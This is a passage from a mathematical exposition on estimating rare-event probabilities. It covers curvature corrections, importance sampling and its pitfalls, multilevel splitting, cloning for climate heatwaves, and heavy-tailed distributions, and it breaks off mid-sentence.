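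3. Integrate over $s$ from the boundary outward. This gives $\frac1r\,e^{-r^2/2}$ times $e^{-\frac12\sum(1-r\kappa_i)y_i^2}$.
4. Integrate over each $y_i$. Each direction contributes a factor $(1-r\kappa_i)^{-1/2}$.

The result is

$$P(z)\approx\frac{1}{r\sqrt{2\pi}}\,e^{-r^2/2}\,\prod_{i=1}^{n-1}(1-r\kappa_i)^{-1/2}.$$

If all the curvatures are zero, the event region is a half-space and the probability depends only on the distance. Engineers call this case the first-order reliability method. They tend to define curvature with the opposite sign, so their formulas contain $1+r\kappa_i$.

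The formula requires $r\kappa_i<1$ in every direction. A sphere around the origin that passes through $\theta^*$ has curvature $1/r$, and a boundary that bent more sharply than the sphere would contain points closer to the origin than $\theta^*$. So the condition nearly always holds at a true minimum, and fails only if the boundary bends exactly as much as the sphere in some direction.

The product in the formula comes from the matrix of second derivatives of $F$ at $\theta^*$, restricted to the directions perpendicular to $\theta^*$ and multiplied by the Lagrange multiplier $\nu$ from the search. The eigenvalues of the resulting matrix are the numbers $r\kappa_i$, and the product is the determinant of the identity minus this matrix, raised to the power $-\tfrac12$. An iterative eigenvalue solver can find these eigenvalues without assembling the matrix, because it only needs the matrix's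 product with chosen vectors. Each such product takes a few extra solves of the equations. Eigenvalues near zero give factors near 1 and can be left out.

### A boundary that curves towards the origin

For two standard normal inputs and the observable $x_1+\tfrac c2x_2^2$, the most likely point where the observable reaches $z$ is $(z,0)$, as long as $cz<1$. The curvature there is $c$, so the correction factor is $(1-cz)^{-1/2}$, which equals 1.41 when $c=0.1$ and $z=5$.

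The half-space assumption fails here, because the event region includes points with $x_1<z$, provided that $x_2$ is large enough. The guarantee that $e^{-I}$ errs on the high side then no longer applies. Tong and colleagues replace the assumption with a weaker one, under which the part of the region on the near side of the touching plane must be too improbable to change the exponent. The corrected estimate can be compared with numerical integration:

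| Threshold $z$ | Smallest rate | Curvature correction | Corrected estimate | Exact probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12.5 | 1.41 | $4.2\times10^{-7}$ | $4.1\times10^{-7}$ |
| 8 | 32 | 2.24 | $1.4\times10^{-15}$ | $1.3\times10^{-15}$ |
| 9.5 | 45.1 | 4.47 | $4.7\times10^{-21}$ | $3.4\times10^{-21}$ |
| 10 | 50 | infinite | none | $3.1\times10^{-23}$ |
| 12 | 70 | 1.87 at each of two points | $5.0\times10^{-32}$ | $5.5\times10^{-32}$ |

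At $z=9.5$ the estimate is 39% too high. The integrand in step 4 has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{1-cz}=4.5$ in the $x_2$ direction. At that distance the boundary has moved one unit towards the origin, so the $s^2$ term from step 2 is no longer small. At $z=10$ the formula divides by zero, although the probability itself does not change abruptly. The boundary now has the same curvature as the circle around the origin, and the higher-order terms that the formula ignores determine the answer.

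Above $z=10$ the most likely point splits in two. At $z=12$ the two points are $(10,\pm6.3)$, with rate 70, compared with 72 at $(12,0)$. As in the Maier–Stein problem, a search that starts on the axis of symmetry stays on it, and here it ends at $(12,0)$. At that point $1-cz$ is $-0.2$, so the formula contains the square root of a negative number. A negative factor proves that the optimiser has not found a minimum. Checking only the determinant can miss this, because two negative factors have a positive product. Adding the contributions of both minima gives an estimate 9% too low.

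Many mild curvatures can cause as much error as a single strong one. If we replace $x_2^2$ with the sum of ten such squares and keep $c=0.1$ and $z=5$, each direction contributes a factor of 1.41, for a combined factor of 32. The exact probability is now $6.7\times10^{-6}$, so the bare exponential of $3.7\times10^{-6}$ is too low, and the corrected estimate of $9.5\times10^{-6}$ is 42% too high. The extreme case is the earlier example of ten inputs at least 6 from the origin, where $r\kappa_i=1$ in every direction and the formula gives no answer.

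### Earthquakes and tsunamis

Tong and colleagues tested the correction on a model of the sea east of Japan whose geometry is based on the 2011 Tohoku earthquake. The random inputs are the slips of 20 patches along a fault. The slips are independent and normally distributed, with mean zero and a standard deviation of 10 m. A linear elastic model converts the slips into a change in the sea floor, and the one-dimensional shallow water equations describe how the resulting wave travels to the coast. The observable is the maximum over time of the mean wave height in a 4 km stretch near the shore.

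The optimiser took between 20 and 38 iterations at every threshold, whether the probability was 5% or $10^{-15}$. In the most likely event, all the patches slip in the same direction, and those in the middle slip the most. The sea floor rises on the side facing the shore and sinks on the far side.

About five of the eigenvalues were large enough to matter. The largest was about 0.5, which is the value of $cz$ in the first row of the table above and on its own raises the probability by 41%. Tong and colleagues compared several ways to get from the exponent to a probability:

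- Plain Monte Carlo with 100,000 samples was usable down to a probability of about $10^{-4}$.
- A constant prefactor, fitted to the Monte Carlo results at moderate thresholds, gave probabilities that appeared too high further out.
- The half-space formula gave probabilities that were too low, because the leading curvatures were all positive.
- The formula with curvature came close to the Monte Carlo results, and its prefactor converged to the one from importance sampling as the threshold rose.

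The importance sampling is the only check below $10^{-4}$, and it used only 100 samples per threshold. It is not fully independent, because its samples were centred on the same most likely point. If the optimiser had missed a second such point far away, both methods would probably have missed its contribution. The probabilities are not forecasts for Japan, because real slips mostly go in one direction, as Tong and colleagues acknowledge, and a real tsunami spreads in two dimensions.

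### Systems with continuing noise

If noise acts throughout the motion, the random input is an entire noise history, and a finer time step means more inputs. Schorlepp, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Methods for Computing Sharp Extreme Event Probabilities in Infinite-Dimensional Stochastic Systems*, show that the formula still holds when the strength of the noise does not depend on the state. Here $r^2/2$ is the smallest action divided by $\varepsilon$, and the matrix of second derivatives becomes an operator on noise histories. The product over its eigenvalues $\mu_i$,

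$$\prod_{i=1}^\infty(1-\mu_i),$$

is known as a Fredholm determinant. It converges because the absolute values of the $\mu_i$ have a finite sum. A limited number of leading eigenvalues is therefore enough, and that number stays the same when the time step shrinks.

The eigenvalues don't depend on $\varepsilon$ either, so for a fixed threshold, one calculation gives the probability at every noise strength where the approximation is valid. The prefactor is proportional to $\sqrt\varepsilon$.

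Schorlepp and colleagues applied the method to fluids as complicated as a randomly forced three-dimensional flow, where the event was an unusually high strain rate. They describe the estimates as quite accurate wherever a comparison with plain Monte Carlo was feasible. For systems with few variables, an alternative that avoids eigenvalues is to solve one matrix equation (a Riccati equation) along the most likely path. The matrix has as many rows as the system has variables, so this approach becomes impractical for a finely resolved fluid.

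The theory covers events within a fixed time and assumes a single most likely path. Escape problems with no time limit need different prefactors, such as the one in Kramers' formula.

### When the strength of the noise depends on the state

In a population model the noise usually grows with the population, and then the determinant above can break down. Schorlepp and Grafke show this in a predator–prey model, where the event is an unusually large prey population at time 10. The eigenvalues shrink only like $1/i$, so the sum of their absolute values diverges. With a finite number of time steps, the full determinant still gives the right answer, but computing it requires nearly all the eigenvalues, and their number grows in proportion to the number of time steps.

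Their remedy builds on a theorem that Gérard Ben Arous proved in 1988. It replaces the product by

$$\prod_{i=1}^\infty(1-\mu_i)\,e^{\mu_i}.$$

For small $\mu_i$ each factor is about $1-\mu_i^2/2$, so the product converges if the squares of the $\mu_i$ have a finite sum. The extra exponentials change the product's value, and a second term, which is finite and can be computed separately, corrects for this. The correction affects the accuracy of the result as well as the computing time. For geometric Brownian motion, a standard model of stock prices, Schorlepp and Grafke calculate an average of exponentials and compare it with the known exact value. With their parameters, the uncorrected continuous-time formula gives a result that is 40% too high.

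In the predator–prey model with $\varepsilon=0.01$, half a million simulations gave a 95% confidence interval of $1.6\times10^{-4}$ to $2.3\times10^{-4}$ for the probability of one such event. The corrected estimate, $1.85\times10^{-4}$, lies inside this interval. The bare exponential is $2.0\times10^{-3}$, about 11 times too high. In a larger comparison, with $9\times10^8$ simulations at each of three noise strengths, the corrected estimates were close to the simulated probabilities over a wide range of thresholds.

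Their second test is much larger. A pollutant leaks steadily into one of four swirling cells of a two-dimensional flow, and the event is a high concentration at a point in the diagonally opposite cell. It can get there in time only if random gusts push it across. On the finest grid, with $256\times256$ points and 2,048 time steps, the full matrix of second derivatives would have $7\times10^{16}$ entries. The number of equation solves hardly depended on the resolution:

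| Spatial grid | Time steps | Equation solves | Prefactor $C$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $64\times64$ | 512 | 1,763 | 0.490 |
| $128\times128$ | 1,024 | 1,808 | 0.508 |
| $256\times256$ | 2,048 | 1,919 | 0.495 |

Here $C$ is the prefactor without its universal part $\sqrt{\varepsilon/2\pi}$. In each case, finding 200 eigenvalues took 1,604 of the solves, and searching for the path took the rest.

For a concentration of 0.15, the values on the finest grid give a probability of $4.4\times10^{-4}$ at $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $2.2\times10^{-6}$ at $\varepsilon=0.05$. To estimate these probabilities with a 10% relative error, plain Monte Carlo would need about 230,000 runs at $\varepsilon=0.1$ and 45 million at $\varepsilon=0.05$. The large deviation method uses the same 1,919 solves for both noise levels. Its estimates agreed well with roughly a million simulations at the stronger noise and half a million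 at the weaker.

Schorlepp and Grafke had to give the optimiser a starting guess that already carried the pollutant diagonally across. From zero noise or a random start, it could get stuck, because almost no pollutant reached the target and the gradient was close to zero.

### Constant, determinant or sampling

The easiest option is to fit a constant prefactor to plain Monte Carlo estimates at moderate thresholds, then use the exponent to extrapolate to more extreme ones. According to Tong and colleagues, Dematteis and colleagues did this in their earlier work. Where they did, agreement with Monte Carlo confirms how fast the probability falls as the threshold rises, but it doesn't independently confirm the probability's level, which was fitted to Monte Carlo.

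A constant prefactor is good enough if moderate events are common enough to count, the extrapolation is short, and the estimate can be off by a factor of a few. For a half-space the prefactor is $1/\sqrt{4\pi I}$, so a constant fitted where the rate $I$ is 3 is three times too large where $I$ is 27. Changes in curvature can reduce or increase this error. In the predator–prey model, $C$ hardly varied at high thresholds, and a fitted constant did nearly as well as the full formula, but in the pollutant problem $C$ varied a lot, and no constant matched the simulated probabilities. Computing the determinant at two or three thresholds shows which case applies.

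The determinant is needed when there are no events to count and fit to, or when the estimate must be accurate to within tens of per cent. It is worth computing only if the time steps are fine enough to give an accurate exponent. In the predator–prey model at $\varepsilon=0.01$, using 250 time steps instead of 4,000 raises the estimated probability by 39%, mostly because the exponent changes.

Sampling is the better choice if any factor $1-r\kappa_i$ is close to zero, if many moderate curvatures add up, if the observable has kinks near the most likely point, or if there is a continuous family of most likely points, although Schorlepp and colleagues note that the formula can be extended to that last case. If there are only a few isolated most likely points, their contributions can be added, provided that the search has found them all. Sampling is also needed for an error bar, because the corrected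 formula is exact only in the limit and gives no estimate of its error at a finite threshold. The work on the determinant is still useful for sampling, because the most likely point and the leading eigenvectors show where to place the samples and in which directions to spread them.

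## Sampling aimed at the rare event

The theorem on random inputs rests on the exact identity that the tail probability equals $e^{-I(\theta^*)}$ times an average over tilted inputs. The proof only bounds this average, but one can also estimate it by simulation, which includes the prefactor, the curvature and all higher-order terms. Large deviation theory is then used only to choose where to sample. A poor choice usually increases the computing time, but it can also give a wrong answer with a small error bar.

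### Importance sampling and its variance

Let $p$ be the density of the random inputs, $A$ the event, and $q$ another density, the proposal, from which we can draw. Multiplying and dividing by $q$ gives

$$P=\int_A p\,dx=\int_A \frac{p}{q}\,q\,dx=\mathbb{E}_q\big[L\,\mathbf 1_A\big],\qquad L=\frac pq.$$

Importance sampling draws $N$ inputs from $q$, runs the system on each, and averages the weights $L$ of those that cause the event, counting the others as zero. The result is unbiased if $q$ is positive wherever $p$ is positive in $A$. Its variance is

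$$\frac1N\Big(\mathbb{E}_q\big[L^2\,\mathbf 1_A\big]-P^2\Big).$$

When $q=p$, every weight is 1, and this is the variance of plain Monte Carlo. The variance is zero only if the event occurs in every draw and every weight equals $P$, which means drawing from the original distribution conditioned on the event. As Touchette notes, that proposal is useless in practice because its formula contains the unknown $P$. The exponentially tilted distribution from the proof of the Gärtner–Ellis theorem is a practical substitute. It makes the event typical, and its weights are known up to a constant that one can often compute.

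Since a variance cannot be negative, $\mathbb{E}_q[L^2\mathbf 1_A]$ is at least $P^2$. A proposal is asymptotically efficient if the exponent of this second moment is twice the exponent of $P$, so that the number of draws needed grows more slowly than any exponential. According to *On asymptotically efficient simulation of large deviation probabilities*, Sadowsky and Bucklew showed that an efficient tilt exists if the Gärtner–Ellis theorem applies. Sadowsky (1996) later unified the special cases in *On Monte Carlo Estimation of Large Deviations Probabilities*. But a tilt that gives the right exponent may not be efficient, as the example of a second route below shows.

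### A Gaussian tail at five standard deviations

For a standard normal variable and $z=5$, the most likely point is 5, and the tilted distribution is a normal distribution with mean 5 and variance 1. The weight of a draw is

$$L(x)=e^{-5x+12.5}=e^{-12.5}\,e^{-5(x-5)}.$$

About half the draws land beyond 5. The first factor is the bare large deviation estimate, $3.7\times10^{-6}$. The second factor, counted as zero for draws that fall short of 5, averages about 0.077, which is the missing prefactor. Completing the square shows that the second moment is $e^{25}$ times the normal tail beyond 10, or $5.5\times10^{-13}$. This is 6.7 times $P^2$, so the relative variance of one draw is 5.7. With 1,000 draws, the relative error is $\sqrt{5.7/1{,}000}$, about 7.5%. Plain Monte Carlo needs $6\times10^8$ draws for the same accuracy.

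The advantage grows with the threshold. At $z=10$, where the probability is $7.6\times10^{-24}$, 1,000 tilted draws still give an error of 11%.

With several inputs, one can shift the whole distribution to the most likely point $\theta^*$. If the boundary of the event region is flat, the calculation is the same as above, with the distance $r$ in place of $z$. If the boundary curves towards the origin, a shift alone may not be enough. Repeating the curvature derivation for the second moment shows that each direction contributes a factor of $(1-2r\kappa_i)^{-1/2}$, which diverges at $r\kappa_i=\tfrac12$, before the curvature correction itself fails at $r\kappa_i=1$. Widening the proposal in that direction to a variance of $1/(1-r\kappa_i)$ fixes this.

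The earlier observable $x_1+0.05\,x_2^2$ with $z=5$ has $r\kappa=\tfrac12$ exactly. The approximation diverges there, but the second moment itself stays finite. Even so, 1,000 shifted draws give an error of 11%. Doubling the variance of $x_2$ brings the error back down to 7.5%. The loss from one such direction is manageable, but the losses multiply when there are many.

For continuing noise, the tilt becomes an extra push. In the convention $dx=b\,dt+\sqrt{2\varepsilon}\,dW$, the forward–backward iteration finds the forcing $2\theta(t)$ that drives the most likely path. One simulates $dx=(b+2\theta)\,dt+\sqrt{2\varepsilon}\,dW$ and gives each trajectory the weight

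$$L=e^{-S_T/\varepsilon}\,\exp\Big(-\sqrt{2/\varepsilon}\int_0^T\theta\cdot dW\Big).$$

Again the first factor is the large deviation estimate, and sampling supplies the correction.

### When there is a second route

Now let the event be $x\ge5$ or $x\le-5.1$. Its probability is $2.87\times10^{-7}+1.70\times10^{-7}=4.57\times10^{-7}$. The most likely point is still 5, so the recipe gives a normal proposal centred there. But the probability that this proposal produces a value below $-5.1$ is about $3\times10^{-24}$. In any sample of realistic size, all the draws that land in the event have $x\ge5$, so the estimate comes out near $2.87\times10^{-7}$ and misses 37% of the probability.

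Nothing in the output looks wrong. The weights are the same as in the one-sided problem and give an estimated standard error of 7.5%, but the true value lies about eight of these standard errors away. More draws only shrink the error bar around the wrong value. The estimator is formally unbiased because a draw below $-5.1$ would get a weight of at least $e^{38}$, enough to offset its rarity. These large weights also make the true variance about $10^{17}$ times that of plain Monte Carlo.

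Glasserman and Wang (1997), in *Counterexamples in importance sampling for large deviations probabilities*, proved that this can happen to proposals derived from a large deviation analysis. In their examples, the variance may fall more slowly than that of plain Monte Carlo, grow as the event becomes rarer, or be infinite. In each example, the event can happen in more than one way. The less likely way can usually be left out when computing the leading exponent, but not when computing the variance, which contains the square of the weight. Guyader and Touchette (2020), in *Efficient large deviation estimation based on importance sampling*, therefore judge a proposal by the joint large deviations of the observable and the weight.

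A huge variance does not always mean a bad estimate, however. If the left threshold is moved from $-5.1$ to $-10$, the left route contributes a negligible $8\times10^{-24}$ to the probability, yet the variance is still about $10^{11}$ times that of plain Monte Carlo. In practice, the important quantity is how much probability lies in regions the proposal rarely samples, which the theoretical variance measures only indirectly.

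### Mixtures and pushes that depend on the state

The simplest remedy is a proposal that covers both routes, here an equal mixture of normal distributions centered at 5 and $-5.1$. The weight is $p$ divided by the density of the whole mixture, whichever half produced the draw. With 1,000 draws the error is 7.8%, and this time it is the true error. *Efficient Importance Sampling for Monte Carlo Evaluation of Exceedance Probabilities* (Chan and Lai, 2007) uses mixtures of tilted distributions to handle Glasserman and Wang's problem more generally. *Efficient computation of extreme excursion probabilities for dynamical systems through Rices formula* (Rao and Anitescu) builds Gaussian mixtures for dynamical systems with random initial states. It demonstrates the method on systems of up to 100 dimensions and reports that the method works best on systems that are only mildly nonlinear.

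A mixture covers only the most likely points already found. Increasing the randomness can help find others. In the example, raising the standard deviation from 1 to 3 produces about 48 events on the right and 45 on the left in a thousand draws. With many inputs, the weights of such draws are useless for estimating the probability, but the draws can still be starting points for the optimiser. Another precaution is to take, say, 10% of the draws from the original distribution. No weight can then exceed 10, and the variance is at most about ten times that of plain Monte Carlo. In theory this limits the error from a missed point, but the plain draws will not find a rare route either.

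If the randomness arrives step by step, the push can depend on where the system is. Suppose $x$ is the sum of many small kicks with total variance 1, and we steer each walk towards the nearer threshold. Walks start nearer the right threshold, but the dividing line is at $-0.05$, so early kicks carry many of them across it. Roughly 30% of the walks end up on the left, not far from the true share of 37%, whereas a fixed push would have sent them all to the right. Changing the push abruptly at the line can still produce a few very large weights for walks that stay near it, so it's better to blend the two pushes there. The ideal push comes from the probability of reaching the event from each state. Large deviation theory approximates that probability by the exponential of minus the lowest remaining action, which is practical to compute for a few variables but rarely for a fluid.

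### Adaptive multilevel splitting

Splitting leaves the dynamics alone and selects among its trajectories. It needs a score, a number that rises as the system approaches the event. With increasing levels $L_0<L_1<\dots<L_n$, where every trajectory exceeds $L_0$ and exceeding $L_n$ is the event, the probability is a product:

$$P=\prod_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{P}\big(\text{score}>L_i\,\big|\,\text{score}>L_{i-1}\big).$$

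A probability of $10^{-9}$ becomes the product of nine conditional probabilities of $0.1$, each easy to estimate. *Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* (2014) names two practical difficulties: computing the conditional probabilities efficiently and choosing the levels. The adaptive version, which engineers call subset simulation, chooses the levels as it runs.

1. Simulate $N$ trajectories and record the highest score that each one reaches.
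2. Discard the trajectory whose highest score is lowest. Call that score $m$.
3. Pick one of the others at random, copy it up to the moment it first exceeds $m$, and continue the copy with fresh noise.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until all $N$ trajectories have reached the event.
5. If this took $J$ replacements, the estimate is $(1-1/N)^J$.

Bréhier, Lelièvre and Rousset (2014) prove in *Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms in an idealized case* that the estimate is unbiased in this case, even when each round discards several trajectories. *Central Limit Theorem for Adaptative Multilevel Splitting Estimators in an Idealized Setting* (2015) explains that "idealized" means one can draw exactly from the conditional distributions, so each replacement is an independent sample from above the current level.

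The variance then follows from a change of scale. Only the ranking of the scores matters, so we can replace each score by minus the logarithm of the probability of exceeding it. On this scale the scores are exponentially distributed with mean 1, and the event starts at $|\ln P|$. The lowest of $N$ such scores lies $1/N$ above the current level on average, and because exponential variables have no memory, every round starts afresh. $J$ is therefore a Poisson variable with mean $N|\ln P|$. Averaging $(1-1/N)^J$ gives exactly $P$, and averaging its square gives a relative variance of

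$$P^{-1/N}-1\approx\frac{|\ln P|}{N}.$$

For $P=10^{-9}$ and 1,000 trajectories, the relative variance is $20.7/1{,}000$, which gives a relative error of 14%. The algorithm replaces about 20,700 trajectories, most of them only in part. Plain Monte Carlo would need about $5\times10^{10}$ full trajectories for the same error.

Real applications fall short of this because a copy shares its past with its parent, and how far short they fall depends on the score. The best score is again the probability of reaching the event from the current state. A poorer score, such as straight-line distance to the target, can fill the ensemble with trajectories stuck in a dead end next to the target. *Statistical behavior of adaptive multilevel splitting algorithms in simple models* (Rolland and Simonnet, 2014) reports slow convergence in systems with only two degrees of freedom, where the variance can be much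 larger than the usual theory suggests.

### Cloning for time averages

For long averages, a natural score is the value accumulated so far. The cloning algorithm uses this score to produce the tilted distribution of whole trajectories without a formula for the push. Its steps are as follows, where $A$ is the observable.

1. Start $N$ trajectories from independent states and run them for a time $\tau$.
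2. Give trajectory $n$ the weight $W_n=e^{k\int A\,dt}/R$, where the integral covers the last interval and $R$ is the ensemble average of the numerator.
3. Replace each trajectory by a random number of copies with mean $W_n$, possibly none, and add or remove a few at random to keep the total at $N$.
4. Repeat until the final time $T_a$, then follow the survivors back through their ancestors.

The reconstructed trajectories are real solutions of the model, but they occur with probabilities proportional to $e^{k\int_0^{T_a}A\,dt}$ times the original ones. The product of the averages $R$ estimates $\mathbb{E}[e^{k\int_0^{T_a}A\,dt}]$, which cannot be estimated from an ordinary record at large $k$. Weighting each trajectory by $e^{-k\int_0^{T_a}A\,dt}$ times this product, divided by $N$, recovers the original probabilities.

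### Ninety-day heatwaves over Europe

Ragone, Wouters and Bouchet (2017), in *Computation of extreme heat waves in climate models*, were the first to apply such an algorithm to a climate model. Their model, Plasim, has about 100,000 variables and ran in perpetual summer with no daily cycle. The observable was the surface temperature averaged over Western Europe and over 90 days. They made six runs with 512 trajectories of 128 days each, at values of $k$ from 10 to 50. They cloned trajectories every 8 days, which is about the correlation time of the temperature. Plasim is deterministic, so identical copies would stay identical. After each selection they changed the surface pressure field by less than one part in 10,000, and the model's chaotic dynamics then separated the copies.

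The six runs each used as much computation as 182 years of ordinary simulation, or about 1,100 years in total, and gave return times of up to $10^6$–$10^7$ years. An ordinary simulation of 1,000 years contained one 90-day heatwave of more than 2 K, while the run with $k=50$ contained several hundred. This was enough to show clearly the weather pattern associated with them. Europe was warm together with parts of North America and South-East Asia, Russia and Greenland were cold, and the jet stream over Europe had shifted north.

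Ragone and colleagues describe the gain as more than two orders of magnitude in one place and more than three in another. The lower figure fits the number of events found. The higher one compares the longest return time with the amount of simulation, which doesn't measure the gain at fixed accuracy. The results agreed with the ordinary simulation for return times of 10 to 300 years. Beyond that, the error bars come from the spread of a few curves, usually three or four, with the less reliable parts trimmed. A separate test on a linear process with noise, which could be simulated for long enough to allow a comparison, supports the long extrapolation. The algorithm matched return times of up to $5\times10^7$ with 160 times less simulation.

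*Computation of extremes values of time averaged observables in climate models* finds that a season is too short for these heatwaves to reach the large deviation limit, where the rate function applies, but that the algorithm does not depend on it because the weights are correct at any duration. However, the relation $\lambda'(k)=x$, which predicts how extreme the events will be for a given $k$, no longer holds, so $k$ needs to be chosen more carefully.

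### One-week heatwaves and a learned weather model

The natural score, the current temperature, fails for a one-week heatwave. Today's temperature in France is a poor predictor of the temperature in the first week of August if that week is three weeks away, so cloning today's warm trajectories wastes the ensemble. *AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather* (Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues, 2025) replaces the current temperature with a forecast. The team trained a neural network on 100 years of Plasim output to predict the model's weather six hours ahead, and chained these predictions into longer forecasts. At each selection, they run 100 slightly different forecasts from every trajectory and use the mean forecast temperature for the target week as its score. The physical model still generates the trajectories.

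Each experiment followed 400 trajectories from 2 July, with selection 10, 5 and 0 days before the target week, which began on 1 August. The model is fast enough to produce a reference sample of 50,000 ordinary simulations, which provides a far more demanding test than the one available in 2017.

| Method | Result against the 50,000 simulations |
|---|---|
| Selection by forecast, 400 trajectories | Accurate up to return periods of 50,000 years |
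| Selection by current temperature, 400 trajectories | Levels off beyond about 100 years, as if heatwaves had an upper limit |
| Plain simulation, 400 trajectories | Accurate up to about 50 years |
| Neural network alone, 50,000 runs | Wrong already at return periods of decades |
| Extreme value fits to 400 simulations | Contain the right answer, with up to four times the uncertainty |

The neural network estimates probabilities poorly, but it is good enough to provide the scores used for selection. An error in the score only makes the selection less efficient, because the weights correct for whatever selection took place. Using a surrogate only for scoring is sensible in any system where the surrogate is fast but unreliable.

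At a return period of 10,000 years, the method produced over 100 times as many events as plain simulation with the same number of trajectories. The variance fell by a similar factor for the US Midwest. For France, the reduction peaked at a factor of 25 and then dropped to 10. Lancelin and colleagues attribute the drop mostly to sampling error in the variance, and they think the difference between the regions is likely due to poorer forecasts for France. The network receives no information about soil moisture, which seems to matter more there.

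These factors leave out the computing time for the forecasts. On the hardware used, the network ran about ten times faster than Plasim, so making 100 forecasts for every trajectory at three selections would take roughly ten times as long as the climate simulation. Leaving out this time is more reasonable for a more computationally demanding climate model, where the network could be thousands of times faster. The return periods are also conditional on the starting state, because all simulations for a region began from the same state of the atmosphere. A "10,000-year" heatwave is therefore one that occurs once in 10,000 summers starting from that state. For France, the starting state was the one that had preceded the hottest target week in the training data.

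### Choosing between the methods

| | Importance sampling at the most likely points | Adaptive splitting | Cloning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best suited to | Known random inputs or noise, few separate routes | Reaching a distant state | Long time averages |
| Must be available | The weights, and usually gradients to find the points | A score that measures progress | An observable whose past value predicts its future |
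| Deterministic dynamics | No difficulty if the inputs are random | Copies need a perturbation | Copies need a perturbation |
| Typical failure | A missed route | Trajectories in a dead end | Nearly all survivors descend from one ancestor |

The choice of method depends mainly on whether usable gradients are available. If an adjoint code exists and the duration is short, few methods do better than importance sampling, since its draws are independent and a few hundred may be enough. In a chaotic system, the gradients grow exponentially with the duration and soon become useless. Splitting and cloning need only a simulator that can be stopped, copied and restarted, but the perturbation applied to the copies must be large enough to separate them before the next selection and small enough to leave the statistics unchanged. Lancelin and colleagues tested several amplitudes and did not select during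 the first 15 days, so that the trajectories could spread out.

### What the checks can catch

The effective sample size, $(\sum w)^2/\sum w^2$ over the weights of the successful draws, shows whether a few draws dominate the estimate. In the Gaussian example it is about 150 for 1,000 draws. A value of 3 would mean that the estimate is unreliable, however small its standard error. Weights alone are not enough for splitting and cloning, because trajectories that share an ancestor are not independent. Treating every trajectory as independent understates the variance, while grouping all descendants of the same ancestor overstates it. Lancelin and colleagues computed both estimates and found that the variance over ten independent runs lay between them. They also traced how far back the hottest trajectories shared an ancestor. In the Midwest, diversity fell quickly beyond return periods of about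 1,000 years, which suggests that many of the most extreme events there were variations on a few.

The spread across repeated runs is the most reliable error bar for this kind of algorithm, but the runs all share the same proposal or score, so they can all miss the same region. In the two-route example, ten runs with the proposal centred on 5 would agree closely, each with an effective sample size of about 150, and all would miss the left side.

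Comparison with plain Monte Carlo at a moderate threshold catches that mistake. For $x\ge2$ or $x\le-2.1$, a proposal centred on 2 usually gives 0.023, while 10,000 plain draws give about 0.041. But suppose the observable equals $x$ everywhere except below $-5.1$, where it jumps to 10, as when a structure suddenly buckles. The two methods then agree at every threshold where plain sampling is feasible, because the region below $-5.1$ adds only $1.7\times10^{-7}$. At $z=5$ the tilted estimate again misses 37% of the probability, yet all the checks pass, because no statistic computed from the draws can reveal a region that none of them reached.

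## Testing the assumptions about tails, smoothness and the model

A sampler can work perfectly and still give the wrong probability, because it estimates how often the event happens under the assumed distribution and equations. Those assumptions need separate tests. The first is for heavy tails, because they leave no exponent to compute. The second is for model error, because a small error in one parameter can distort the estimate more than weeks of careful optimisation improve it.

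| Order | What to check | Sign of failure | What to do then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Whether the random inputs have light tails | The average excess over a threshold rises with the threshold | Use the formulas for a single big jump |
| 2 | How far plausible errors in the model move the answer | Parameter values that fit the data equally well give very different probabilities | Report the range, and measure the parameter responsible |
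| 3 | Whether the observable varies smoothly with the inputs over the whole duration | The exponent keeps shrinking as the duration grows | Shorten the duration, or use splitting or cloning |
| 4 | Whether the system has instabilities that produce extremes | The histogram has a Gaussian centre and a much flatter tail | Estimate the unstable episodes separately |
| 5 | Whether the model reproduces the moderate extremes on record | Simulated and recorded tails differ by more than their error bars | Fit a tail to the data instead |

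Ignored dependence and missed routes, covered earlier, belong on the same list.

### Heavy tails and the single big jump

A Gaussian observable exceeds its mean by more than six standard deviations with probability $9.9\times10^{-10}$. For a Student t distribution with five degrees of freedom, rescaled to the same variance, the probability is $2.9\times10^{-4}$, about 290,000 times larger. The two distributions are similar near the centre. A thousand draws from the t distribution contain on average 3.6 values more than four standard deviations from the mean, against 0.06 for the Gaussian, so the evidence for the heavier tail may be a few outliers that an analyst might be inclined to delete.

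The mean excess plot uses more of the data. For each threshold $u$, it shows the average amount by which the observations above $u$ exceed it. As $u$ increases, this average stays constant for an exponential tail, falls for a Gaussian tail, and rises along a straight line for a power-law tail. *Distributionally robust tail bounds based on Wasserstein distance and f-divergence* (Birghila, Aigner and Engelke, 2021) includes the plot for 2,167 Danish fire insurance claims of more than a million kroner. It rises in a roughly straight line between thresholds of 10 and 20 million. Under the paper's fitted tail, claims above 10 million exceed that threshold by 14 million on average, and claims above 20 million exceed theirs by 24 million.

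With a power-law tail, $\mathbb{E}[e^{kX}]$ is infinite for every positive $k$, so there is no exponential tilt. A different estimate replaces Cramér's theorem. For a sum $S_n$ of $n$ independent terms with mean zero and a sufficiently high threshold $s$,

$$\mathbb{P}(S_n\ge s)\approx n\,\mathbb{P}(X\ge s).$$

One term accounts for nearly all of the deviation, while the others take typical values. *Large deviations for random walks under subexponentiality* explains that the formula includes the factor $n$ because the jump can occur at any of the $n$ steps. The formula covers subexponential distributions, a class of heavy-tailed distributions that includes power laws and the lognormal.

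The average of 100 values from the t distribution above, which has variance 1, reaches 1 when their sum reaches 100, or ten standard deviations of the sum. The normal approximation gives a probability of $7.6\times10^{-24}$ for this event, and the single-jump formula gives $2.6\times10^{-8}$. The single-jump estimate is about 15% too low because it ignores the ordinary fluctuations of the other 99 terms.

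The same formula shows why there is no exponential rate. With this t distribution, the probability that an average of $n$ terms reaches a fixed level above the mean falls like $n^{-4}$. Doubling $n$ therefore divides the probability by 16, whereas with a light tail it would roughly square the probability. Under the t distribution, the probability's logarithm grows in magnitude only like $\ln n$, so dividing it by $n$ gives zero in the limit, and the rate function is zero at every level above the mean.

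Large deviation results do hold with other speeds, such as $\ln n$ for power laws. If the tail is a stretched exponential, $\mathbb{P}(X>x)=e^{-x^r}$ with $0<r<1$, the probability that the average exceeds its mean by $a$ behaves like $e^{-(na)^r}$, with speed $n^r$. Closer to the mean, the normal approximation still applies. In the example with 100 terms, the normal tail and the single-jump term are equal at about 4.7 standard deviations of the sum, and the single-jump term is larger further out. The threshold $s$ in the formula must lie beyond this crossover, which depends on the distribution and on $n$.

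Sampling remains possible. For continuous variables, each of the $n$ terms is equally likely to be the largest, so

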